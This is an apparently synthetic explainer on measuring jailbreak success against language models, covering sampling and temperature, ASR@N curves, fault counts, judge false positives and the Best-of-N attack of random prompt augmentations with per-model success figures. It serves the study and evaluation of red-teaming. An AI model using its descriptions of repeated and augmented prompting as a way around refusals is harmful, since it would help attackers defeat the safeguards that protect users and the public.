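# Language-model failures as probabilities: attack success curves and fault counts

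## Failures that occur only some of the time

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or a weapon, and some users try to get the answer anyway. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as "a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means that the attacker is the user who sends text to the model. Red-teamers are testers who play this attacker, and their results are used to judge how easily the model can be jailbroken.

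A list of known failures is less useful for a language model than a list of bugs is for most software, because a model can refuse a request ninety-nine times and comply on the hundredth. The length of the list depends on how often the testers tried, so two competent teams can test the same model and produce different lists.

### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick one token at random, which is called sampling. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so an unlikely early pick can change the rest of the answer. This matters particularly for refusals. NIST lists attacks that target the opening words of the answer, on the theory that an answer that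 starts by agreeing will tend to continue that way.

Temperature is a number that sets how far the draw strays from the likeliest token. The software divides each score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities, as the programming site Real Python explains. For a token with score $z_i$ at temperature $T$:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model's whole answer depended on one draw between a token that begins a refusal and a token that begins to comply, with probabilities of 99% and 1% at temperature 1. The chance of complying would be about 9% at temperature 2 and about 1 in 10,000 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the model would refuse every time.

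A real answer depends on hundreds of random draws, and the simple conversion no longer works. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The labels became less stable as the temperature rose, but full compliance was rarest at the highest temperature, possibly because those answers were less coherent.

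Over the twenty runs, between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed label at least once, depending on the model. This range is only a rough guide. Some of the changes were only between a refusal and a partial answer, and requests for copyrighted text, where the line between allowed and forbidden is blurred, were far less stable than the rest. But twenty runs can also miss rare failures. A prompt with a 1% chance of compliance would produce no compliant answers in twenty runs about four times in five, and so would appear stable.

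Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the variation either. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers sent a large Qwen model the same harmless question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses varied because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change a sum slightly. On an ordinary server, that order depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. When the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 responses were identical, but only whoever runs the server can make that change. In Larsen's data, between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label across five runs at temperature 0, though inconsistent labelling accounts for some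 of those changes.

Testers cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out of their requests, and Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6. Testers of these models have to use the vendor's setting, and so do attackers who use the same interface.

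Wording is the other source of variation. Even changes to a prompt that a human reader would think unimportant can change the scores. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied how attacks fare over thousands of tries, using small random changes to the prompt, called augmentations, such as altered capitals or shuffled letters. Their attack still worked at temperature 0, because each new augmentation gave the model a slightly different input. But text prompts that had worked once succeeded only about 30% of the time when sent again unchanged at temperature 1, so the original successes depended on both the wording and the random draw.

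### Goals, attempts and success rates

A jailbreak test starts from a list of goals, each a harmful request that the attacker tries to get the model to fulfil. An attempt consists of one prompt sent for a goal, the one answer that the model samples, and one verdict on that answer. A judge, which may be a person or a program, gives the verdict, and "success" always means success for the attacker. The budget is the number of attempts that a tester or attacker makes at each goal.

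The per-attempt probability, written $p$, is the chance that a single attempt at a given goal succeeds. It belongs to a combination of goal, attack, model and judge; change any of them and $p$ may change as well. Nobody observes $p$ directly. Testers see successes and failures, and usually report an attack success rate, or ASR. ASR@N is the share of goals on which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds:

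$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{\text{goals with at least one success in } N \text{ attempts}}{\text{all goals in the test}}$$

ASR@$N$ is the share of requests that get at least one successful answer in $N$ attempts, so it can be high even when the model refuses almost every time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B, a small and fairly old open model, 50 harmful requests in plain words, with no jailbreak technique. With one attempt per request, none succeeded. They then sent each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running such models. Their strictest judge, a language model applying written scoring rules, found at least one success for 25 of the 50 requests. ASR@1 was therefore 0%, and ASR@100 was 50%.

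The measured success rate also depends on the judge. A cruder program that only looked for stock refusal phrases put ASR@100 at 100%, partly because it counted incoherent text as successful. One author read the answers and got about 42%. That reading was informal, and nobody repeated the whole experiment, so the exact level is uncertain, though the evidence for a rise from zero is stronger.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) also assumes that every harmful query has a hidden per-attempt probability, but counts a query as broken only if all of its attempts succeed. That measure falls as attempts accumulate, whereas ASR@N, which requires only one success, can only rise. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$ = 50%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 99.9%, and the chance that all ten succeed is 0.1%. Comparing two published success rates therefore requires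 checking which rule was used for each.

### What a fault count is for

Software engineers distinguish failures from faults. *Software Reliability Theory* defines a failure as an event in which the user perceives that a program has stopped delivering the expected service. A fault is a defect that causes failures until somebody removes it, so one fault can cause a thousand failures. The fault count is the number of distinct faults that testers have found in a system or estimate it contains.

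Testers want that number because it lets them estimate how many faults they have not found. If a team finds and fixes 40 faults in the first month of testing, 20 in the second and 10 in the third, and the halving continues, the total will come to 80 and about 10 are still in the program. Reliability growth models make such estimates with proper statistical methods, using the record of faults found and fixed to predict future failures and often the number of faults remaining. They have a mixed reputation. A chapter on software reliability from the US National Academies judges them to be of limited use for predicting how reliable a system in development will become, mainly because corrections sometimes introduce new defects. Still, someone who collects jailbreaks would understandably like to report that they have found 70 and expect about 10 more.

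Counting faults suits ordinary software because its failures are repeatable. The National Academies describe software problems as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give the same result. A programmer who has an input that crashes a program can therefore reproduce the crash at will, trace it to a line of code, and check that the repair worked.

In software reliability, chance comes in through the inputs. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, considers a design flaw triggered by a proportion $p$ of the possible inputs. If inputs arrive at random, testers may wait a long time for one that triggers the flaw, but that input will then trigger it every time. By contrast, on the figures of Hughes and colleagues, a jailbreak prompt that has just worked will more often than not fail when the tester sends it again.

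### One goal with a 1% chance

The difficulty shows up with a single goal. Let its per-attempt probability be 1%, and let the attempts be independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that $N$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^N$, and the chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p$ = 0.01 this gives:

| Attempts at the goal | Chance of at least one success |
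|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% |

If an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts, a tester who tries once will almost certainly report that the model refused, while one who tries 100 times will probably report a jailbreak. Testers can disagree even when they make the same number of attempts. Among many teams making 100 attempts each, about 37% would see no success, another 37% exactly one, and 26% two or more. Nguyen and colleagues use the same formula for repeated attempts, but warn that it may not describe an attacker who adapts to earlier refusals, or a set of requests that differ in difficulty.

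The 1% figure is also consistent with different causes. Every wording of the request might have a 1% chance of working, or one wording in a hundred might work every time and the rest never, which would be much closer to Miller's design flaw. If the attacker draws a fresh random wording for each attempt, both cases produce exactly the table above. Only resending a prompt that has worked would tell them apart. The 30% that Hughes and colleagues found suggests that real jailbreaks lie in between.

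So does this model have no flaws, one flaw, or one hundredth of a flaw?

When an attack succeeds only occasionally, a single attempt will usually suggest that the model has no flaw, but repeated attempts can show that it does. Counting a flaw for every goal whose chance of success, $p$, is above zero would make the count meaningless. The temperature formula gives every token some probability, and so gives some probability to almost any text, including harmful answers. (Many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which makes some texts impossible, but hardly all the harmful ones.) The number of flaws would then be close to the number of goals on the tester's list, for strong and weak models alike. A tester could count only the goals with $p$ above some threshold, but would have to justify the threshold, which amounts to a guess about how many times an attacker will try.

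A goal that an attack achieves with probability $p = 0.01$ can be counted as one hundredth of a flaw. The sum of $p$ over all the goals is then the expected number of successes from one attempt at each. But very different models can have the same sum. If attacks on one model succeed 1% of the time for each of 100 goals, and attacks on another always succeed for one goal and never for the other 99, both models have "one flaw". An attacker with 100 attempts per goal would achieve about 63 goals on the first model and exactly one on the second.

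There are two serious solutions. Miller's keeps the count of faults and gives each fault its own rate, which is how often it causes a failure per unit of testing. The 1% goal then counts as one fault with a rate of 0.01 per attempt. It is as real as a fault with a rate of 0.5 but takes longer to appear. Testers estimate the faults not yet seen from how quickly the others appeared. To use this on a language model, they must be able to tell when two jailbreaks are the same fault and have reason to think there is a definite total number of faults.

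Another way to report these failures is to drop the count of flaws and give success as a function of effort. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting goal-level success against the number of repeated requests, because this distinguishes a model with a low risk per attempt from one that withstands persistent asking. For a goal with a 1% chance of success per attempt, the curve would show 1% at one attempt, 63% at a hundred and 95% at three hundred. The report would not give the number of remaining flaws, so readers would instead have to consider how many attempts an attacker is likely to make.

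## Defining an attempt, a success and the unit to count

Fault counts and attack success curves are both calculated from a list of attempts, each with a prompt, an answer and a verdict. The tester has to choose which attempts to count, what qualifies as a success, and how many successes it takes to call a goal broken. Any of these choices can change the reported number several-fold.

### Strings, goals and answers

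Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt at one goal, and a tester sends 1,000 prompts for that goal, each altered in a different way. About 20 will get a harmful answer, though chance could easily make it 11 or 29. The tester could correctly report 20 jailbreaks, one jailbreak or a 2% success rate, depending on whether the unit is the exact prompt string, the goal or the single sampled answer.

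| Attempts at the goal | Successful strings, on average | Chance that the goal breaks | Expected share of successful answers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 20 | over 99.99% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 200 | over 99.99% | 2% |

The number of successful strings mostly measures the tester's effort. It has a limit in principle, but no tester will reach it. A request with 60 letters can be capitalized in about a billion billion ways, and if 2% of those succeed, there are about 20 million billion successful strings to find.

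The number of goals an attack achieves cannot exceed the size of the test set, which was 159 for Hughes and colleagues and 50 for Nguyen and colleagues. It also depends on how the list divides up the possible harms. Nguyen and colleagues used a list from which earlier researchers had removed near-duplicates, yet three of its 50 requests concern breaking into a government database. A single weakness in that area could therefore add three to the count.

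Luck also affects which goals an attack breaks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran the same attack on the same undefended model with three random seeds. The lists of broken goals had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 means identical lists and about 0 means unrelated ones. Grading one set of answers twice gave a correlation of 0.93, so most of the disagreement came from the attack and not from the judge. One team may well break a goal that another team fails to break.

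Of the three numbers, only the share of successful answers does not grow with the budget. It estimates $p$, or the average $p$ over a set of goals, but an average can hide large differences between goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested 100 harmful prompts over a range of temperatures. The average success rate of a single answer stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures, while the success probabilities of the individual prompts spread out.

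The goal is the natural unit for measuring what a persistent attacker could get, because one harmful answer is enough, whichever string produced it. ASR@N therefore counts goals. But we learn little by comparing a single-attempt rate for one attack with a best-of-several rate for another. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one.

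Some attacks also make it hard to say how many attempts took place. Nguyen and colleagues tested one that keeps rewording a request in light of earlier refusals. It ran five searches of up to five rewordings each, so the target model could produce 25 answers for one goal, but the final judge received only five. This attack broke 64% of goals on Vicuna, a small open model, against 32% for a rival attack that got a single answer per goal. When the researchers gave the rival five answers and cut the rewording attack to one search of five, the rival broke 66% of goals and the rewording attack 16%. Fewer searches also meant fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a budget should count every answer the target model gives during an attack, including those the attacker throws away.

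### Sending a successful prompt again

Counting strings would make more sense if a string that worked once kept working. Hughes and colleagues checked this by taking prompts that had already produced a harmful answer and sending each of them 100 more times, unchanged, at temperature 1 and at temperature 0. For text prompts, the average shares of harmful answers were:

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
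|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

The simple averages of the two columns are 29% and 33%. The paper's summaries match neither these averages nor each other. The introduction gives about 20%, the main text gives 30% for temperature 1, and the table caption gives 32% for temperature 1 and 47% for temperature 0. It is therefore better to quote the figures for single models.

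At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or hardly ever. The 51.7% average for Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore means that roughly half of the prompts were dependable, not that each worked half the time. Some prompts fell in between, partly because answers from commercial servers vary even at this setting. For *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless questions ten times each to two newer Claude models at temperature 0. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

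So at temperature 0 many successful strings behave much like ordinary software bugs. At temperature 1 a string has a success rate of its own. Call that rate $q$. It differs from string to string, and $p$ is its average over all the strings that the attack might generate. Strings with a high $q$ are more likely to turn up among the successes, so a string that has worked once will work again with an average probability of

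$$\frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]} = p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{p}$$

where $E$ stands for the average over strings and $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ for the variance of $q$. If all strings are equally good, the variance is zero, and on a goal with $p$ = 2% a successful string would work again only 2% of the time. If every string works always or never, the result is 100%. A result of 30% would fit a goal on which one string in 15 works 30% of the time and the rest never do. In that case 1,000 different strings would include about 67 that can work, of which a single try each would reveal about 20. The tester's list of successful strings would be missing most of the strings that can succeed.

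The table cannot show how much strings differ, because it averages over easy and hard goals. Almost any wording will often work on an easy goal, so a high repeat rate there is not evidence that the string is unusually effective. To separate the string's effect from the goal's difficulty, a tester would have to compare each string's repeat rate with the $p$ of its own goal.

Strings might still be worth counting if a tester could sort them into families and treat each family as one flaw. Hughes and colleagues looked for such families and found none. They gave the models lists of altered prompts that had worked and lists that had not, and asked for a description of each, but the models' answers identified no difference. In the audio version of the attack, they compared settings such as speed, pitch and background noise with the content of the request and found no significant relationship. Asking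 a 2024 model to spot a pattern is a fairly weak test, and strings that look unrelated may still trigger the same process inside the model. Until someone finds a way to group them, a tester who counts strings has little choice but to count each one separately.

### One success, or success every time

ASR@N requires at least one success in $N$ attempts, so it measures whether a patient attacker can get the harmful answer at all. Monteuuis and colleagues require success in all $k$ tests, which measures whether a particular prompt is dependable. Dependability matters to someone who wants to share the prompt, or to a researcher collecting prompts to test other models.

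Under the "all $k$" rule, a prompt that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing ten tests in a row. As $k$ grows, the share of prompts that pass shrinks toward the share that never fail. The rule is therefore a poor measure of danger, since an attacker with the 90% prompt would rarely need more than two tries.

It also matters whether the tester repeats the model's answer or only the judge's verdict. Monteuuis and colleagues tried four attacks on five open models, using two versions of the judge Llama Guard. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, depending on the combination. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, the drop disappeared. If each verdict had concerned a new answer, some drop would almost certainly have remained, because the model was still sampling at random. The ten verdicts evidently concerned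 the same answer, so the drop measured how often the judge gave inconsistent verdicts.

With the judge's temperature at 1, the effect could be very large, with one attack's success rate falling from 86% to 32% under the ten-verdict rule. The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper refers in one place to a test set of only ten prompts. Ten verdicts on one answer still count as one attempt, and testing whether a prompt works dependably requires ten new answers.

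Setting the judge's temperature to 0 is an easy way to make its verdicts repeatable, but the judge can then make the same mistake every time.

### What the verdict means

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to whichever program did the judging.

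The researchers then gave the same answers to eight automated judges. On 520 answers from Llama 3 8B, the success rate ranged from 1.9% with the strictest judge to 7.7% with the most lenient. One of the researchers labeled the same answers by hand and got 5.0%. The strictest judge had missed 14 answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The most lenient had flagged 32 answers that were apparently refusals, mostly to requests about bombs and other weapons. Its input includes only the answer, not the request, and it can misclassify a refusal that mentions a bomb as dangerous.

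The cutoff for a success can matter as much as the choice of judge. One of the eight judges scored answers from 1 to 5. Across two models, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% when only 5s did.

Some of these differences are errors, but others reflect real disagreement about what counts as success. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the model did what the request asked from whether the result could cause harm. In their labeling, instructions for a weapon or a hack counted even if they would not work, but fake news had to be believable. Hughes and colleagues counted any information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. Both rules are defensible, but the same model would get different scores under them. Researchers therefore need to report their rule, the judge and its version, and any cutoff, as Wan and colleagues recommend.

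### How a judge's mistakes add up

A judge's false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls successes. Even a very low rate can ruin an ASR@N measurement, because a single false verdict is enough to break a goal. If the rate is $f$ and the mistakes are independent, the formula for real successes applies with $f$ in place of $p$, and gives the chance that a goal that no attempt can break will still look broken:

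| False-positive rate | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A judge that wrongly marks one failed attempt in 1,000 as a success would pass most validation tests. But with 1,000 attempts per goal, the measured ASR would be about 63% even for a model that nobody can jailbreak. Keeping it below 5% would require an error rate of no more than about one in 20,000, which is too low to detect by checking a few hundred labeled answers.

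A judge's mistakes are probably not independent. If it tends to mistake refusals about bombs for successes, its false positives will be concentrated on a few goals. The false ASR would then be lower than the formula gives for the same average error rate, though the judge would almost always count the affected goals as successes.

Missed successes do less damage. If a judge overlooks half of the harmful answers at random, a goal with $p$ = 2% appears to have $p$ = 1%, and 1,000 attempts will still almost certainly record at least one success. More attempts will not help, however, if the judge overlooks a whole category of harm.

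The same judge can also be reliable on one goal and nearly useless on another. If it misses no successes and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 95% of the answers it flags as harmful on a goal with $p$ = 2% are harmful. On a goal with $p$ = 0.01%, the kind that large budgets are meant to find, only about 9% are.

People can catch a judge's false positives by reading the answers it flags, which takes far less work than reading every answer. In a test of 159 goals with 1,000 attempts each, a judge with a 0.1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 159 of the 159,000 answers if none were harmful. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand. They also automatically filtered out common false positives, such as answers of 50 words or fewer and answers that mostly repeated the request.

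Hughes and colleagues stopped the attack on a goal at the first flagged answer. If a person later rejected that answer, the goal was counted as unbroken even though the attack had not used its full budget. The researchers say this is why success appeared to level off for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 at large budgets. A tester can avoid the problem by resuming the attack after each rejected answer.

Human review can change measured success rates a great deal. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from four open models. They rated 1,437 of the answers harmful, about 22% (the paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently by mistake). The paper corrects an attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. On one model, this correction moved the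 Best-of-N attack of Hughes and colleagues from the highest success rate of the attacks tested to the lowest.

That correction is too harsh for goals with many flagged answers, since one genuine answer is enough. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) allows for this by estimating the chance that at least one flagged answer is genuine. By that estimate, false positives often affected repeated sampling less than a single attempt, because most runs produced several harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged answers for a goal before counting that goal as broken.

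Even several flagged answers can all be false, however. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a goal that no attack can achieve would still collect about ten flagged answers in 10,000 attempts. Adding more automated judges does not reliably fix this. In the same audit, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request and were still wrong, so a person has to read the answers.

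## Measuring how success grows with attempts

Much of what researchers know about attack success over large numbers of attempts began with an experiment Hughes and colleagues released in December 2024. They took 159 goals from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, excluding requests for copyrighted text and those that depend on an accompanying document. For each goal, a program repeatedly altered the request at random, sent it to the model at temperature 1, and used GPT-4o to classify the answer. The program stopped when GPT-4o flagged an answer as a success or after 10,000 failed attempts. People then checked the flagged answers.

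| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | Cost of 100 attempts per goal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $3 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $34 |

When the researchers sent each of 159 requests once, in plain words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one (0.6%). When they tried 100 altered versions of each request, it complied at least once for 41% of the requests, and with 10,000 versions, for 78%. All of these models are long superseded, so the figures are not a sound basis for judging a current model.

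On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the attack goals achieved within 10,000 attempts were achieved within the first 100. On the Gemini models, the share was 22% to 30%.

On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per goal cost about $9, including the judge's fees, and succeeded on half of the goals. Raising the budget to 10,000 attempts cost $866 and brought the total to 89%. On the cheapest models, the judge accounted for 95% of the cost. A cheaper judge would reduce that cost, but a judge's false positives distort the results most when the number of attempts is large.

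Each curve describes one attack on one model, with one form of input. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues needed 6,000 attempts per goal to reach 74% success with random alterations alone, but 218 when they combined the alterations with a second known technique. With 7,200 attempts per goal on GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 87% of goals when the request was text and 56% when it was writing in an image. In the version of the paper published in 2025, they add that the attack also works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

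### Repetition, altered wording and temperature

The rise from 0.6% to 78% could come from repeating the request or from altering it, since the attacker did both. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times unchanged at temperature 1. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 altered prompts succeeded on 24% of goals, 3.5 times as many as plain repetition. On GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, altered prompts did better by factors of 22 and 3.5, but it is unclear which factor belongs to which model. The paper's text probably swaps the two models' results, since it gives attack success rates of 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude, while the cost table gives 66% and 57%.

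Repeating the same prompt can be enough for an attack to succeed on a weaker model, as Nguyen and colleagues found with Llama 2-7B. But on the stronger models of 2024, most of the success came from rewording the prompt.

Temperature mattered less. Repeating the whole attack at temperature 0 lowered ASR by only 0.7% on Claude 3 Opus, though by 27.7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers describe the effect as surprisingly small. Resending the same prompt unchanged at temperature 0 barely raised ASR on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

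### The fitted curve

ASR cannot exceed 100%, so its curve has to flatten, and a flattening curve is hard to compare by eye. Hughes and colleagues therefore plotted the negative natural logarithm of ASR, which falls toward zero as ASR approaches 100%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 0.89 at 100 attempts, 0.47 at 1,000 and 0.25 at 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the budget roughly halved it. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, such points lie on a straight line, which corresponds to the formula

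$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b}$$

This is a power law, meaning that one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. The constant $a$ determines the ASR the formula gives for a single attempt, which is $e^{-a}$. The constant $b$ determines how fast the left-hand side falls as attempts increase. Making ten times as many attempts divides it by $10^b$.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, list the fitted constants for the same text attack. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $a$ is 3.436 and $b$ is 0.312, which gives an ASR of 3% at one attempt, 44% at 100 and 82% at 10,000. The fitted values at 100 and 10,000 attempts are three or four percentage points above the measured ones. The 3% is for an altered prompt, so it does not contradict the 0.6% for a plain request. Over six models, $b$ ranged from 0.26 to 0.49 and $a$ from 2.6 to 6.3. The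 formula did not fit a seventh model, Llama 3 8B, because its ASR rose too fast.

When ASR is high, its negative logarithm is close to the share of goals that no attempt has yet broken. At an ASR of 95%, for example, both are about 0.05. In this range, with $b$ at about 0.3, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts to halve that share. Hughes and colleagues had no theory that predicted the formula. They chose it because the data looked straight on the graph, and they also used it to forecast success at larger budgets.

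### Calculating ASR@N from stored attempts

A tester can estimate the whole curve from one set of attempts, without running a separate experiment for each budget. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at a goal and two succeed. The estimated success rate for an attacker with three attempts is the chance that three of those ten, drawn at random, include at least one success. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts from ten, and 56 of them use only the eight failures, so the chance is 64 in 120, or about 53%.

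For $k$ successes in $M$ stored attempts, the chance that $N$ draws include at least one success is

$$1-\frac{\binom{M-k}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}$$

where $\binom{M}{N}$ is the number of ways to choose $N$ attempts from $M$. If there are fewer than $N$ failures in the record, every draw must include a success and the result is 1. The tester calculates this for each goal and averages over the goals to get ASR@$N$. One set of records gives every budget up to $M$.

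Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced this estimator to measure how often a model would write at least one correct program in several tries. They drew 200 answers to each of 164 programming problems and calculated the success rate for up to 100 tries. Schaeffer and colleagues later applied the same formula to jailbreaks.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. If the attempts are independent, any $N$ of them that the tester picks without looking at the results will all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The formula averages over every possible choice of $N$ attempts, and an average of quantities with the same expected value has that expected value too.

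An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. If $M$ equals $N$, there is only one way to draw the attempts, so each goal scores either 0 or 1. Storing more attempts than the target budget reduces the noise, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that for large $M$ the variance shrinks in proportion to $1/M$. However, extra attempts do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 100 or 159 goals.

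The number of ways to choose 100 attempts from 10,000 has 242 digits, which can be too large for ordinary software to handle. Chen and colleagues avoid computing such large numbers by multiplying one factor at a time. In the example, the chance that all three attempts fail is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 47%.

The same records can also be used to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to get a first success. For $k$ successes in $M$ attempts, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, calculate the expected position of the first success in a random ordering as $(M+1)/(k+1)$. With two successes in ten attempts, the first success comes at attempt 3.7 on average.

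### Why the simpler formula misleads

It is tempting to estimate $p$ as $k/M$ and put that into the formula for repeated attempts:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{M}\right)^N$$

This is the plug-in estimate. In the example it gives 49%, while the exact formula gives 53%. Chen and colleagues explain that the plug-in estimate is equivalent to putting each attempt back before drawing the next, so the same failure can be drawn twice.

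The plug-in estimate is too low on average. For a goal with $p$ = 1%, the true chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. The plug-in estimate would average 47% if the tester had stored 100 attempts, and about 62% if the tester had stored 1,000. Two testers could therefore report different ASRs for the same model and budget only because one had stored more attempts.

The bias comes from the curvature of the formula. By chance, $k/M$ is too low in some tests and too high in others. These errors average out in the estimate of $p$, but not after the formula raises $1-k/M$ to a high power, because underestimating $p$ raises the estimated chance of total failure more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) applies the same argument to tests that require every attempt to succeed, where the plug-in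 estimate of success is too high.

The worst case is a goal with no recorded successes. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts and all fail. The plug-in estimate of $p$ is then zero, so the estimated chance of success is 0% for any number of attempts. Yet if $p$ is actually 1%, 20 attempts will usually all fail, but 100 attempts will usually include at least one success.

The error does not average out over many goals. If a test set had 100 goals, all with $p$ = 1%, about 82 of them would show no success in 20 attempts, and the plug-in estimate for those would be zero at any number of attempts. Most of the other 18 would show one success, and the formula would then put their chance of success within 100 attempts at nearly 100%. The estimated ASR@100 would be about 18%, against a true value of 63%. On a graph, the curve would level off at about 18%, as if the remaining goals were safe, when 20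 attempts were just too few to produce a success on them.

The exact formula also gives 0% for a goal with no successes, but only for budgets up to the 20 attempts that the tester made. It gives no estimate for a budget of 100, because you can't draw 100 attempts from a record of 20. Any formula that does so needs further assumptions, since *Pass@K Policy Optimization* proves that no unbiased estimator exists when the number of stored attempts is smaller than the budget.

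In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) compared the exact formula with a fitted statistical model on mathematics and science questions. The formula was more accurate in all six comparisons that required no more attempts than were stored. They recommend using the formula in that range and a fitted model only for larger numbers of attempts. The same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks, though per-attempt probabilities may be distributed differently.

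### Runs that stop at the first success

The exact formula requires the tester to fix $M$ in advance. Many attack programs stop at the first success, which saves money but leaves each broken goal with exactly one success and a value of $M$ that depends on luck. The formula then reduces to $N/M$, or 1 if $M$ is no larger than $N$, and lucky short runs pull the average up. For a goal with $p$ = 1%, the estimated chance of success would average 4.7% for one attempt and 85% for 100 attempts, compared with true values of 1% and 63%.

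If a run stops at the first success, the tester can still count a goal as broken at budget $N$ when its first success came within $N$ attempts. This estimate is unbiased for every budget up to the run's limit, although it is noisier than one from a full record.

The problem probably affects the field's most famous curve, published by Hughes and colleagues. They stopped at the first success, then smoothed their curves by simulating 100 runs, each drawn at random without replacement from each goal's record. If their description is complete, this procedure amounts to using $N/M$. Their figures at 100 and 1,000 attempts would then be too high, by about ten percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 attempts, judging by the slope of the published curve. The figures at 10,000 attempts would be unaffected.

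Schaeffer and colleagues, who reused the data, acknowledge that these runs stopped early. They add that the program sent its attempts in batches of 60, so the attempts were not quite independent. They consider both points minor for their own argument.

### Whether the attempts really differ

Even a full record can mislead if its attempts are copies of one another. The exact formula holds for draws from any list, but it describes an attacker's chances only if each stored attempt was a new try. For that, the attempts must vary in the prompt, the model's sampling, or a random element in a defense.

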